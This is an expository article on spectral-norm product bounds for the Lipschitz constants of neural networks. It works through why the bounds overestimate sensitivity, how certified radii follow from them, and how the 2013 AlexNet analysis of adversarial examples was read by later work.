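# Spectral-norm product bounds and the true sensitivity of trained neural networks

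## Lipschitz constants, spectral norms and the product bound

A neural network that classifies images passes a list of pixel values through a series of layers and returns one score per class; the class with the highest score is the prediction. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported that barely visible changes to an image could make such networks misclassify it. They named the altered images adversarial examples. To look for the cause, they calculated how much each layer can magnify a change in its input and multiplied these factors together. The product, called the spectral-norm product bound, is an upper limit on how fast a network's scores can change as its input changes.

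The product tends to be large for trained networks, and researchers disagree about what this implies. Many believe that networks with small Lipschitz constants resist attack better. Liang and Huang (2020), in *Large Norms of CNN Layers Do Not Hurt Adversarial Robustness*, reject the usual inference from large layer norms to vulnerability. The dispute depends on a few quantities that are easy to confuse.

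### The Lipschitz constant

Take two inputs x and x′. Divide the distance between the two outputs by the distance between the two inputs. The Lipschitz constant of a function f is the largest value this ratio reaches over all pairs of inputs:

Lip(f) = sup ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖, over all x ≠ x′

Here ‖·‖ is the Euclidean norm, the square root of the sum of squares, and "sup" means the largest value, or the limit if no pair attains it. The function 3x has Lipschitz constant 3. The function x² has none, because it gets steeper without end, but between −1 and 1 it has a local Lipschitz constant of 2. A local constant is defined the same way, but with both inputs confined to a region. For image classifiers the region is usually a small ball around one image, since an attacker who wants to stay unnoticed can change the image only slightly. A local constant never exceeds the global one, and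 it can be far smaller if the function is steep only where no real image lies.

A classifier's Lipschitz constant is a property of its scores. The predicted label jumps at decision boundaries. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking* that a classifier that predicts more than one class is therefore not strictly Lipschitz.

The Lipschitz constant can also be expressed using derivatives. The Jacobian J(x) is the matrix of derivatives of every score with respect to every pixel at the input x. For a tiny step v, the scores change by about J(x)v. We can split the straight line from x to x′ into tiny steps, and no step can change the output by more than its length times the largest stretch of any Jacobian along the line. So the Lipschitz constant equals the largest Jacobian stretch over all inputs. The same holds within a ball, because the straight line between any two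 points in a ball stays inside it.

### The spectral norm of a layer

A fully connected layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix W and adds a fixed bias vector. The bias cancels when we subtract one output from another, so the layer's Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which W can lengthen a vector. This factor is the spectral norm of W, written ‖W‖, and it equals the largest singular value of W.

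Let W be the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). It sends (1, 1) to (3, 3), which is three times as long, and leaves (1, −1) unchanged. It stretches vectors in every other direction by a factor between 1 and 3. For example, it sends (1, 0) to (2, 1), a stretch of √5 ≈ 2.24. The spectral norm of W is the largest of these factors, 3.

A full singular value decomposition of a large matrix takes a lot of computation, so power iteration is usually used instead. It starts from a random vector, multiplies it by W and then by the transpose of W, rescales the result to length 1, and repeats. Each round turns the vector further towards the direction that W stretches most. Starting from (1, 0) in the example, the successive estimates of the spectral norm are 2.24, 2.98 and 2.9998. According to the survey *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026), the error shrinks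 geometrically, at a rate that depends on the ratio of the second-largest singular value to the largest, so the method needs more rounds when the two are close.

These estimates approach the norm from below, so they don't prove an upper bound on it. In *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) therefore add an error term to the estimate. With 128 random starts, they put the probability at less than 10⁻¹² that the corrected estimate is still below the norm.

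### From layers to the network

Between the weight matrices sits an activation function, most often the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers by zero and leaves positive ones alone. For a given input, each ReLU unit is therefore either on (it multiplies by 1) or off (it multiplies by 0). Write the on/off choices of layer k as a diagonal matrix Dₖ(x) of ones and zeros. A network with K weight matrices, biases left out for brevity, is then

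f(x) = W_K D_{K−1}(x) W_{K−1} … D₁(x) W₁ x

The full set of ones and zeros is called the activation pattern. Wherever the pattern stays the same, the network is a linear function plus a constant, and its Jacobian is the matrix product that multiplies x.

Composition multiplies constants. If g changes by at most a times the change in its input, and h by at most b times the change in its own, then h applied after g changes by at most a × b times the original change. The remaining ingredient is the ReLU, whose Lipschitz constant is 1. Two positive numbers keep their distance, two negative ones both become zero, and a positive and a negative one move closer together. Putting the pieces in a row gives

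Lip(f) ≤ ‖W_K‖ × ‖W_{K−1}‖ × … × ‖W₁‖

This is the product bound. It also follows from the Jacobian, because the norm of a matrix product is at most the product of the norms, and a diagonal matrix of ones and zeros has norm at most 1.

Other components need their own factors. In Luo and colleagues' table of activation functions, the sigmoid has constant 1/4 and GELU, a smooth relative of the ReLU, about 1.13. After training, batch normalisation multiplies each channel by a fixed number, so it counts as another linear layer. A residual block, which adds its input to the output of the layers it wraps, has a constant of at most 1 plus that of those layers. Max-pooling, which keeps the largest value in each window, has constant 1 if the windows do not overlap; if a value can enter n windows, Tsuzuku and colleagues bound the constant by √n. Standard attention layers, the core of transformer models,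 have no finite global constant because their steepness grows with the size of the input, so the product bound is a tool for feed-forward and convolutional networks.

### Norms of convolutional layers

Most image classifiers use convolutional layers, which slide a small block of weights, the kernel, across the image and take a weighted sum at each position. A convolutional layer is a linear map, so it has a matrix, and the norm of the layer is the spectral norm of that matrix. Grishina, Gorbunov and Rakhuba (2024), in *Tight and Efficient Upper Bound on Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers*, write out the matrix for a kernel (K₀, K₁, K₂) moving over four numbers with zeros beyond the edges. It has rows (K₁, K₂, 0, 0), (K₀, K₁, K₂, 0), (0, K₀, K₁, K₂) and (0, 0, K₀, K₁).

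For a realistic layer with 64 input channels, 64 output channels and an image of 32 × 32 positions, W has 65,536 rows and 65,536 columns, which is more than four billion entries. Power iteration avoids writing W out, because running the convolution multiplies by W and automatic differentiation multiplies by its transpose.

The Fourier transform gives another way to compute the layer's norm. It breaks an image into waves of different frequencies. A convolution that wraps around at the edges of the image rescales each wave and mixes its channels, but never turns one frequency into another. The giant matrix therefore splits into one small matrix per frequency, here 1,024 matrices of size 64 × 64, and the layer's norm is the largest of their spectral norms. With a single channel, each small matrix is one number, and the layer's norm is the largest magnitude in the Fourier transform of the kernel.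 *LEAN* (2020), a method for removing surplus weights, uses this shortcut.

Sedghi, Gupta and Long (2018), in *The Singular Values of Convolutional Layers*, built an exact algorithm on this decomposition. For c channels and an n × n image, it takes on the order of n²c²(c + log n) operations, according to *LFA applied to CNNs* (2025). In the example, that is roughly 300 million operations, compared with about 10¹⁴ for decomposing the full matrix. Szegedy and colleagues had already used a Fourier formula in 2013 to find norms between 2.75 and 11 for the five convolutional layers of AlexNet, an image classifier.

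Many layers pad the image with zeros instead of wrapping around. For large images, the difference between the two layers' norms is negligible, according to *LEAN*. Grishina and colleagues recall a safer result, that the largest norm over all frequencies, including those between the 1,024 grid points, is also an upper bound on the norm of the zero-padded layer.

A popular shortcut for convolutional layers flattens the kernel into a matrix with one row per output channel and takes its spectral norm. This matrix is much smaller than the layer's full matrix, and its norm generally differs from the layer's. For example, a single-channel 3 × 3 kernel of ones flattens to a row of nine ones, with norm √9 = 3. But the layer makes a uniformly grey image nine times as bright, and its true norm, with wrap-around edges, is 9. For a kernel with a single 1 in the middle and zeros elsewhere, both norms are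 1. There is therefore no fixed conversion factor, but for an h × w kernel moving one pixel at a time, the layer norm lies between the flattened norm and √(hw) times the flattened norm.

The flattened norm never overestimates a layer's true spectral norm, but for a 3 × 3 layer it can be too small by a factor of up to 3. Over ten such layers, the error could compound to a factor of 59,049. A product of flattened norms is therefore not a guaranteed upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant. Before comparing published "products of spectral norms", one needs to check whether any of them use flattened norms.

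### Upper and lower bounds

The exact Lipschitz constant of most trained networks is unknown, because computing it is NP-hard in general. Researchers can instead bound it from below and above. A lower bound is easy to compute, because the constant is at least the ratio of output distance to input distance for any pair of inputs, and at least the norm of the Jacobian at any single input. The largest Jacobian norm over a finite set of inputs is a sampled lower bound. An upper bound is harder to get because it must be proven to hold for every input, including untested ones. The product bound is one such upper bound.

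A network small enough to solve by hand shows the arrangement. Feed two inputs through the matrix W from above, apply the ReLU, and subtract the second result from the first:

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(2x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂)

The first layer has norm 3 and the second, the row (1, −1), has norm √2, so the product bound is 3√2 ≈ 4.24. At the input (1, 1), both units are on and the Jacobian is (1, −1), with norm √2 ≈ 1.41, so the Lipschitz constant lies between 1.41 and 4.24. At the input (1, −1), only the first unit is on and the Jacobian is (2, 1), which raises the lower bound to √5 ≈ 2.24. Two units allow four activation patterns, and the other two give no larger norm. The true constant is therefore 2.24, and the product bound is 1.9 times as large.

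A real network has too many activation patterns to check them all. If the largest sampled gradient norm is 10 and the product of spectral norms is 10,000, the product may be a thousand times too large, or it may be nearly right and the sampling may have missed the inputs where the gradient is largest. More samples can raise the lower bound of 10, and a better proof can lower the upper bound of 10,000.

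### The certified radius

An upper bound on the Lipschitz constant becomes a statement about attacks once one sets it beside the logit margin M, the gap between the score of the correct class and the highest other score. (Logits are the scores before the final softmax step that turns them into probabilities.) Suppose L is an upper bound on the constant of the scores and an attacker adds a perturbation of length ε. The vector of scores then moves by at most Lε. The attacker does best by spending the whole movement on two classes, pushing the winner down by some amount a and the runner-up up by the same a. That movement has length √(a² + a²) = √2 × a, so a can be at most Lε/√2, and the gap closes by 2a, which is √2 × Lε. As long as this is less than M, the prediction stands. No perturbation shorter than

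M / (√2 × L)

can change it. This is the certified radius, which Tsuzuku and colleagues prove in general form. The same reasoning works for an image that the network gets wrong, with M measured from the class it predicts. As Brau and colleagues stress, the guarantee is then that the network stays wrong.

Suppose pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white) and the margin for some image is 5. If L = 2, the radius is 5 / (1.414 × 2) ≈ 1.77. Flipping three pixels from black to white moves the image a distance of √3 ≈ 1.73, so flipping any three pixels this way cannot change the network's prediction. If L = 1,000,000, the radius is about 0.0000035. The smallest possible change to one pixel in an 8-bit image is 1/255, roughly a thousand times larger, so the guarantee covers no 8-bit image except the original.

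Now suppose both figures describe the same network, with a true constant of 2, which nobody has managed to compute, and a product bound of 1,000,000. The guarantee from the product bound is useless, yet no attack shorter than 1.77 exists. A huge L therefore leaves safety unproven but doesn't show that an attack exists. Szegedy and colleagues made the same point about their own figures, writing that "large bounds do not automatically translate into existence of adversarial examples".

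They added that small bounds guarantee that no such examples can appear, but this holds only if L is small relative to the margin M. Multiplying the last weight matrix by 1,000 multiplies every score, L and M by 1,000, but leaves the predictions and the certified radius unchanged. A Lipschitz bound reported without margins therefore cannot show how vulnerable a classifier is.

Replacing the product bound with a smaller valid constant gives a larger certified radius. Tsuzuku and colleagues arrange four quantities so that each is at most the next: the margin divided by the product bound, the margin divided by the true global constant, the margin divided by the local constant around the image, and the size of the smallest successful attack. The factor √2 goes with each division, and the local constant must be taken over a ball at least as large as the radius it certifies. When they tested this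 ordering on trained networks, they had to replace both the global and local constants with the largest gradients they could find. These gradients are lower bounds on the constants, so dividing by them can give a radius that is too large, and the result is no longer guaranteed to be at most the size of the smallest successful attack.

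## The 2013 argument from layer norms to instability

Szegedy and colleagues published their spectral analysis in December 2013 to explain one of their own results. They had used an optimiser to search for the smallest pixel change that would make AlexNet give a chosen wrong label to a photograph it had classified correctly. AlexNet labelled every altered photograph shown in the paper as an ostrich. Many altered images also fooled networks that had a different number of layers or were trained on different data.

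Section 4.3 of "Intriguing properties of neural networks" examines how much each layer can magnify a change in its input, as a possible cause of the instability. The paper acknowledges that this analysis doesn't account for the transfer of adversarial examples from one network to another, and the section leaves that question aside.

### Bounding each layer of AlexNet

AlexNet sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. It has five convolutional layers and three fully connected ones, with ReLUs, max-pooling and contrast normalisation in between. (Contrast normalisation divides each value by a measure of the activity around it.)

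The first convolutional layer has a stride of 4, meaning its kernel moves four pixels at a time. A pattern that repeats every four pixels therefore produces a uniform output, just as a constant input does. Because the stride is 4 in both directions, 16 input frequencies map to each output frequency, so the paper's Fourier formula gives this layer matrices with 96 rows, one per output channel, and 3 × 16 = 48 columns, one for each pairing of an input channel with one of the 16 frequencies.

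Szegedy and colleagues took max-pooling to have Lipschitz constant 1, which is right only when the pooling windows don't overlap. AlexNet's windows are 3×3 with stride 2, so a single value can enter four windows and the constant is √4 = 2. With three pooling layers, a strict product bound needs an extra factor of 8.

For contrast normalisation they studied the function x / (ε + ‖x‖²)^γ and showed that its constant is at most ε^(−γ) when γ is between 0.5 and 1. With γ = 0.75, this factor is 0.59 if ε = 2 and about 32 if ε = 0.01, so the normalisation can lower the product or raise it a great deal. They did not work out the factor for AlexNet. Their table covers the eight weight layers only:

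| Layer | Size | Stride | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution 1 | 3 × 11 × 11 × 96 | 4 | 2.75 |
| Convolution 2 | 96 × 5 × 5 × 256 | 1 | 10 |
| Convolution 3 | 256 × 3 × 3 × 384 | 1 | 7 |
| Convolution 4 | 384 × 3 × 3 × 384 | 1 | 7.5 |
| Convolution 5 | 384 × 3 × 3 × 256 | 1 | 11 |
| Fully connected 1 | 9,216 × 4,096 | – | 3.12 |
| Fully connected 2 | 4,096 × 4,096 | – | 4 |
| Fully connected 3 | 4,096 × 1,000 | – | 4 |

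For convolutions, the size lists the input channels, the kernel's height and width, and the output channels.

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* concludes from the first row that instabilities can appear as early as the first convolutional layer. But the norm of 2.75 means only that some change to the image, possibly one that no attacker would use, becomes 2.75 times as long when it passes through the layer. A layer's norm also depends on how the network's scaling is divided between layers. In a plain ReLU network, we can divide the first layer's weights and biases by 2.75 and multiply the second layer's weights by 2.75. Every image still gets the same scores, but the first layer now has norm 1. AlexNet's contrast normalisation prevents this rescaling after the first layer, but the same rescaling works between the fully connected layers, so their norms of 3.12, 4 and 4 could be changed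 without affecting AlexNet's vulnerability.

### The bound beside the attacks

The product of the eight numbers, which Szegedy and colleagues did not calculate, is 792,792. With the factor of 8 for overlapping pooling it would be 6.3 million, and a later calculation of AlexNet's product bound gives 36.2 million. The calculation below uses the smallest figure because it is the most favourable to the argument.

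The paper reports an average distortion of 0.006508 for the AlexNet attacks, over 64 examples with pixel values from 0 to 1. Distortion here is the root-mean-square change per value, so the average is less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. A 224 × 224 image with three colours has 150,528 values, so the Euclidean length of the change is 0.006508 × √150,528 ≈ 2.5.

To find the certified radius we also need the logit margin, which the paper doesn't report. Suppose that it is 10 for a typical photograph. The radius is then

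10 / (√2 × 792,792) ≈ 0.0000089

The attacks that Szegedy and colleagues found have length 2.5, about 280,000 times the distance of 0.0000089 within which the product bound rules out attacks. Between those two distances, the bound does not determine whether an attack exists.

The margin of 10 is an assumption, and the radius grows in proportion to it. A margin of 1 would give a radius of 0.00000089, and a margin of 100 would give 0.000089. For the radius to reach 2.5, the margin would have to be about 2.8 million.

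The calculation also assumes that the network takes pixel values from 0 to 1, the range used for the attack sizes. Some image classifiers take values from 0 to 255 instead. If the norms in the table come from such a network, a change of 1 on the 0-to-1 scale is a change of 255 at the first layer. The product on the 0-to-1 scale is then about 2 × 10⁸, and the radius shrinks to about 0.000000035. Image preparation usually either keeps the 0-to-1 range or stretches it, so a different convention would probably widen the gap between the radius and the attack sizes.

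The attack length of 2.5 may overstate the distance to the nearest misclassified image. The optimiser searched for one particular wrong label and could have missed smaller perturbations that produce that label or another wrong one. If the nearest misclassified image were ten times closer, the gap would still be a factor of 28,000.

Assuming a margin of 10, we can also use the attack to find a lower bound on AlexNet's Lipschitz constant. To overturn that margin, a perturbation has to move the vector of scores by at least 10/√2 ≈ 7.1. A perturbation of length 2.5 that does this has been stretched by a factor of at least 2.8. This lower bound is tiny compared with the upper bound of 792,792. A network with a true constant of 3 could be open to attacks of the same length, so the observed attacks don't need anything like the magnification that the table allows.

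### A valid argument in one direction

Szegedy and colleagues cautioned that small bounds rule out adversarial examples but large bounds need not produce them, which fits the logic of the certified radius. If a perturbation of length ε changes the prediction, then L is at least margin/(√2 ε). The existence of attacks therefore implies that the bound can't be small, but a large bound doesn't imply that attacks exist.

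This limits how much the table could add to what Szegedy and colleagues already knew, because they had found the attacks before they measured the norms. With a margin of 10, the attacks imply that any valid upper bound on AlexNet's Lipschitz constant is at least 2.8, so only a calculation error could have produced a smaller product. They wrote that their norms are consistent with the attacks, which is true, but any product of at least 2.8, however large, would also have been consistent.

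Comparing networks would have been more informative. If networks with larger products could be fooled by smaller perturbations, that would be some evidence that the product tracks vulnerability. The paper gives attack distances for several digit classifiers of different depths, but gives layer norms only for AlexNet, so it does not make this comparison.

Based on this analysis, the 2013 paper suggested that penalising each layer's upper bound during training might reduce the network's error on new images. It didn't claim that the penalty would stop attacks, and it included no experiment to test the suggestion.

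### How later work read the argument

*Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers (2014)*, a set of slides for a reading group at Carnegie Mellon University, was an early response. The presenter objected that Szegedy and colleagues "can only upper-bound" the Lipschitz constant, and that the constant is a global property while the attacks are local. The second objection would hold even if somebody computed AlexNet's constant exactly, because the function could be steepest far from any photograph.

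The presenter offered a different explanation. Training rewards a network for its answers on a finite set of images with large gaps around each one, so nothing in training discourages sharp changes within those gaps. David Choi, a member of the audience, suggested that the effect might be generic in very high dimensions, where most points lie close to some decision boundary unless the margin is very large. The AlexNet figures fit this suggestion quite well. A change of under two brightness steps per value adds up to a length of 2.5 only because there are 150,528 values, and the network then has to stretch that change only modestly to alter its answer.

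One observation in the slides supports using a worst-case measure such as the spectral norm. Random noise with a root-mean-square size of 0.1 left a digit classifier 51% accurate, while adversarial changes of only 0.063 reduced its accuracy to 0%. The direction of a change therefore mattered more than its size, and the spectral norm measures a layer's effect in its worst direction. But multiplying the layers' spectral norms assumes that a change lies in every layer's worst direction at once.

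*Spectral Norm Regularization for Improving the Generalizability of Deep Learning* (Yoshida and Miyato, 2017) tests a method very close to the 2013 suggestion, although it cites Szegedy and colleagues only for adversarial examples. The method adds a penalty to the training objective, equal to a small constant times the sum of the squared spectral norms of all layers. Yoshida and Miyato wanted to improve accuracy on new images and did not attack their networks. With training batches of 4,096 images, the penalty gave the best test accuracy in all four combinations of network and dataset. With batches of 64, weight decay, which shrinks all the weights, did slightly better in two of the four.

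The caveat does not appear in their paper, but their main derivation is consistent with it. They show that the stretch at any input is at most the product of the norms, and conclude that it "suffices" to bound each norm. They are claiming that small norms are enough for low sensitivity, not that large norms cause high sensitivity. They are less careful when they interpret their results. They found that the gradient of the loss at test images rises with the gap between training and test accuracy, and recommend the penalty because it reduces the gradient "at any point". The penalty actually reduces the upper limit on the gradient, and the gradient may already be far below that limit. They also penalise the norms of flattened kernels, which can be smaller than the layers' true norms.

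Cisse, Bojanowski and colleagues (2017), in *Parseval Networks*, made robustness to attack the goal. They credit Szegedy and colleagues with the idea of regularising spectral norms for robustness, and note that the 2013 paper had offered no algorithm or experiment. Their starting point is an inequality for the average loss under attack:

loss under attack ≤ ordinary loss + λ × Λ × ε

Here λ is the Lipschitz constant of the loss function (at most √2 for the usual log-loss), Λ is the network's Lipschitz constant, and ε is the size of the attack. For AlexNet, with the product of layer norms in place of Λ and ε = 2.5, the extra term is about 2.8 million. A classifier that gives each of 1,000 categories the same probability has a loss of only 6.9, so the inequality is consistent with anything from perfect robustness to total failure. With Λ = 1 the extra term is about 3.5, which is small enough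 for the inequality to restrict the loss meaningfully.

Cisse and colleagues infer from this inequality, and from a similar one for generalisation, that it is "critical to control the Lipschitz constant". The inequality shows that a small constant is enough to limit the damage, but it doesn't show that one is necessary, which "critical" suggests. They also point out that the constant can grow exponentially with depth. A residual block whose inner layers have constant 1 gets a bound of 2, so twelve such blocks in a row get a bound of 2¹² = 4,096. The true constant does grow this fast in some networks, such as a stack of layers that each double their input, but the calculation can't show whether it does in trained networks.

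Their remedy is to keep the rows of each weight matrix close to orthonormal (perpendicular and of length 1), which holds the matrix's singular values near 1, and to replace the sums in residual blocks with weighted averages. The resulting networks were usually somewhat more accurate than ordinary ones against a simple one-step attack. The paper doesn't repeat the 2013 caveat, and it comes closer than the other 2017 paper to treating layer norms as a cause of vulnerability.

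By 2020 the causal reading was common enough that Liang and Huang laid it out step by step in order to dispute it. On this reading, large layer norms give the network a large global Lipschitz constant, which gives it a large local constant around real images. The scores then change so sharply there that the prediction flips. Liang and Huang show that large layer norms don't force the global constant to be large, since the directions the layers stretch most may not line up, and that a large global constant doesn't force the local ones to be large. The last step is also weak, because scores can change a lot without changing their order, for instance if every class gains the same amount.

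Liang and Huang list Szegedy and colleagues among the sources of the common belief that networks with small Lipschitz constants are more robust. The attribution is fair because the 2013 paper does state that small bounds give protection, but Szegedy and colleagues explicitly declined to infer vulnerability from large norms.

Later papers routinely warn that the bound is loose. In *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias*, Kuang, Xu and colleagues (2026) collect assessments of the product from seven papers, from Szegedy and colleagues, who called it "conservative", to a 2024 paper that judged such bounds often too high to give meaningful certificates. They cite reports that the product is loose by factors ranging from 100 to more than 10²⁰. They accept that it is a poor estimate when nothing constrains the weights during training. They propose training networks against the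 product directly, with an activation function that removes some of the sources of looseness.

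## Mathematical reasons the product overestimates sensitivity

The proof of the product bound loses information at two steps. It replaces the norm of a product of matrices by the product of their norms, and it ignores which ReLU units can be on at the same time. Both losses show up in a network with two inputs and three hidden units, which Geuchen, Stöger and colleagues (2023), in *Upper and lower bounds for the Lipschitz constant of random neural networks*, use as a counterexample:

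f(x, y) = −ReLU(x − y) + ReLU(y − x) + ReLU(2x − y)

The first two terms add up to y − x. The gradient is therefore (1, 0) where 2x > y and (−1, 1) where 2x < y, and the Lipschitz constant is √2 ≈ 1.41. The hidden layer has spectral norm 2.96 and the output layer √3, so the product bound is 5.13.

If the matrices are multiplied together before taking the norm, the largest Jacobian norm over all eight on/off patterns of the three units is 2.83. It comes from the pattern with the first two units on and the third off, which no input produces because x − y and y − x cannot both be positive. The product bound's overestimate, a factor of 3.6, is therefore 1.8 from multiplying norms times 2 from counting impossible patterns.

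### Layers that stretch different directions

Suppose one layer multiplies its input by diag(10, 0.1) and the next multiplies by diag(0.1, 10). Both matrices have spectral norm 10, so the product bound is 100. But the second matrix undoes the first, and the pair has Lipschitz constant 1, with or without a ReLU between them. Ten such pairs in a row have a product bound of 10²⁰ and still have Lipschitz constant 1.

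Every matrix has a top input direction, which it stretches most, and a top output direction, to which it maps that input. Scaman and Virmaux (2018) point out in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* that the product bound is exact only if each activation layer carries the top output direction of one matrix onto the top input direction of the next. In the diagonal example these two directions are perpendicular, which is the worst case. For two rank-one matrices with no ReLU between them, the norm of the pair is the product of the two norms times the cosine of the angle between these two directions, so at 60 degrees the product bound is twice the true norm.

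In a wide layer, two random directions are almost perpendicular. With 4,096 units, the cosine of the angle between them is typically about 1/64. A ReLU layer can increase this overlap by switching off the units where the two directions have opposite signs, which leaves only positive terms in the dot product. Scaman and Virmaux prove that, with the best choice of units, the overlap approaches 1/π ≈ 0.32 as the width grows. For five weight matrices with four ReLU layers between them, the product bound is then too large by a factor of at least π⁴ ≈ 97. The true factor may be larger, because there may be no input that switches off exactly those units.

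This calculation assumes that each matrix stretches one direction far more than any other. Scaman and Virmaux give a version that depends on r, the ratio of the second-largest singular value to the largest. At r = 0.1, their formula multiplies the product by 0.54 per ReLU layer instead of 0.32, so four layers lower the bound by a factor of 12. At r = 0.5 it guarantees no reduction, because an attacker who misses the top direction can use the second one with little loss. They describe the improvement for random directions and small r as the best one can hope for, and they don't claim that trained networks meet those conditions.

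The norm of the product of all the weight matrices accounts for misalignment, but it is not an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of a ReLU network. For example, the network ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) computes |x|, which has Lipschitz constant 1, while the same network without ReLUs computes x − x = 0. Geuchen and colleagues show that, for any chosen factor, a random network with two inputs and three hidden units has a positive probability of having a Lipschitz constant that exceeds that of its ReLU-free version by that factor.

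With one hidden layer, a ReLU network's Lipschitz constant is always at least half that of the same network without the ReLUs. Along the direction that the ReLU-free network stretches most, the units that are on far out at one end are off far out at the other, and vice versa. The slopes at the two ends therefore add up to the slope of the ReLU-free network, so at least one of them is half of it or more. This guarantee fails with two hidden layers, because the second layer can switch off everything that the first passes on.

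### Patterns that no input produces

The simplest network of this kind, from Kuang and colleagues, is

f(x) = ReLU(−1000 × ReLU(1000x))

The function f(x) = ReLU(−1000 · ReLU(1000x)) is zero everywhere, because the inner ReLU is never negative and multiplying its output by −1000 never gives the outer ReLU a positive input. Its Lipschitz constant is therefore 0, but the product bound is 1000 × 1000 = 10⁶, so the ratio of the bound to the true constant is infinite. A steep slope would require both units to be active at once, and no x activates both.

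A unit can also be steep only on a range that the earlier layers may or may not reach. Consider

g(z) = 1,000,000 × ReLU(1 − ReLU(z))

where z is the output of some earlier unit. The value of g stays at a million while z is negative, falls to zero as z rises from 0 to 1, and stays there. If z never enters the interval from 0 to 1, g is constant and contributes nothing to the network's sensitivity. If z does enter it, g multiplies changes in z by a million. To tell the cases apart, one has to know which values the earlier layers can produce, and the norms don't contain this information.

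Most activation patterns in a wide ReLU network cannot occur for any input. *Optimal estimates for the $\ell^p$-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks* (Dirksen, Finke and colleagues, 2025) shows that a network with d inputs and L hidden layers of N units has at most (eN/(d + 1))^(L(d+1)) activation patterns. With 10 inputs and one hidden layer of 1,000 units, that is about 2 × 10²⁶ patterns, out of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 10³⁰¹ on/off settings of the units. The pattern that would best align the layers is usually not one of those that can occur.

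### Biases

Kuang and colleagues prove that the product bound equals the Lipschitz constant of a single layer, made up of a matrix, a bias and an activation function, if the matrix is square and typical (no special coincidences among its entries). The proof uses an input at which every unit is at its steepest. For ReLUs, this is an input that turns every unit on, which exists because a typical square matrix is invertible.

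The result no longer holds with a second weight matrix, because the biases then determine where each unit turns on and whether the units' slopes add or cancel. For example, a network could have one input, 100 ReLU units and one output, with every incoming weight equal to 1 and outgoing weights that alternate between −1 and 1. Each weight matrix then has norm √100 = 10, so the product bound is 100.

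- If every bias is 1, each unit cancels its neighbour. The output is always zero and the constant is 0.
- If the units with outgoing weight −1 have bias 1 and the others have bias −1, only the first group is on when x is between −1 and 1. The output falls by 50 for each step of 1 in x, and the constant is 50.

The two networks have the same weights, so a bound that ignores biases must be at least 50 for both, even though one computes a constant function. This applies to the product and to bounds computed by semidefinite programming, a more elaborate method that Kuang and colleagues criticise for the same reason.

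Kuang and colleagues build the same kind of example for the smooth tanh activation as for ReLU, using m pairs of units with opposite outgoing weights. The product bound is 2m whatever the biases are. With equal biases the pairs cancel, and with biases of 0 and 1 the true constant is at least 0.58m. For a sum of 2d sine waves, each with weight 1, the product bound is 2d. This is exact if all the waves are in step, but if every second wave is shifted by half a period, the waves cancel and the true constant is 0. In the ReLU and tanh examples, the gap between the bound and the true constant can be as large as the width of the layer, and Kuang and colleagues infer that it can grow exponentially when such layers are stacked.

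### Rescaling that leaves the function unchanged

Dividing one layer's weights and biases by a positive factor λ and multiplying the next layer's weights by λ changes neither the function a ReLU network computes nor its product bound. Rescaling a single hidden unit's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights in the same way also preserves the function but can change the product. Kuang and colleagues use this single-unit rescaling to prove that every ReLU network has an equivalent whose product bound is arbitrarily large. As λ grows, the norm of the outgoing matrix grows in proportion to it, but the norm of the incoming matrix does not shrink to zero because the other units' rows do not change.

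The proof requires at least one other active unit in the layer and a non-zero outgoing weight, and ordinary networks meet both conditions. In a layer with a single unit, the two changes cancel and the product stays the same.

The two-unit network ReLU(2x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂) has a true Lipschitz constant of 2.24 and a product bound of 4.24. Dividing the first unit's incoming weights by λ = 1,000 and multiplying its outgoing weight by λ gives an incoming matrix with rows (0.002, 0.001) and (1, 2) and norm 2.24, and an outgoing row (1000, −1). This raises the product bound to about 2,236 but leaves every output, and so the result of every attack, unchanged.

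Many sets of weights compute the same function, and they can have different products of spectral norms. Whether an attack on an image succeeds depends only on the function. In a ReLU network, multiplying one hidden unit's incoming weights and bias by a positive constant and dividing its outgoing weights by the same constant leaves the function unchanged, but it can raise the product above any chosen threshold. A network that resists every perturbation of a given size can therefore have an arbitrarily large product, so a large product does not prove that a network is vulnerable.

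This argument doesn't rule out a correlation among networks that people train in practice, because ordinary training does not rescale units at random. Ji and Telgarsky (2018), in *Gradient descent aligns the layers of deep linear networks*, recall an earlier result about gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps. In ReLU networks, gradient flow keeps the difference between any two layers' sums of squared weights constant, so a network whose layers start at similar sizes cannot end up with one very large layer and one very small one. The product may therefore carry some information about trained networks, but only measurements on those networks can establish how much.

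Rebalancing can also lower the product, and Kuang and colleagues used it that way on a trained network. In the diagonal example, dividing the first unit's incoming weights by 10 and multiplying the second's by 10, with the opposite changes to the outgoing weights, turns both matrices into the identity and removes all the looseness. Rebalancing doesn't help with the two-unit network above, because λ = 1 already gives the smallest product and the remaining factor of 1.9 comes from directions that do not line up.

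Kuang and colleagues show exactly when the product bound is tight for networks without activation functions whose square weight matrices W₁, …, W_L multiply to the identity. The true constant is then 1, and the product of the norms equals 1 exactly when every matrix has condition number 1, meaning that it stretches all directions equally. Because the matrices multiply to the identity, the others together form the inverse of W_L, so the product of all the norms is at least ‖W_L‖ × ‖W_L⁻¹‖, which is the condition number of W_L. If the product of the norms is 1, this condition number must be 1 too, and the same argument works for the remaining matrices.

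With two layers, the product bound is exactly the condition number, which for the matrix diag(10, 0.1) is 10/0.1 = 100, as found above. Kuang and colleagues conclude that an optimiser free to move among weights that compute the same function could make the bound tight by penalising the product. They prove this only for linear networks that compute the identity. For ReLU networks, they conjecture it and test it by training.

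### How slack compounds with depth

Small overestimates in each layer multiply into a large one in a deep network. If each layer's norm overstates its real effect by a factor of 1.1, the product for 50 layers is about 117 times too large. With a factor of 1.5, it is about 600 million times too large.

One can estimate this slack for randomly initialised networks. He initialisation, a common way to choose starting weights for ReLU networks, draws each entry of an n × n matrix from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2/n. By a standard result on random matrices, the spectral norm of this matrix is close to 2 × √n × √(2/n) = 2√2 ≈ 2.83 when n is large.

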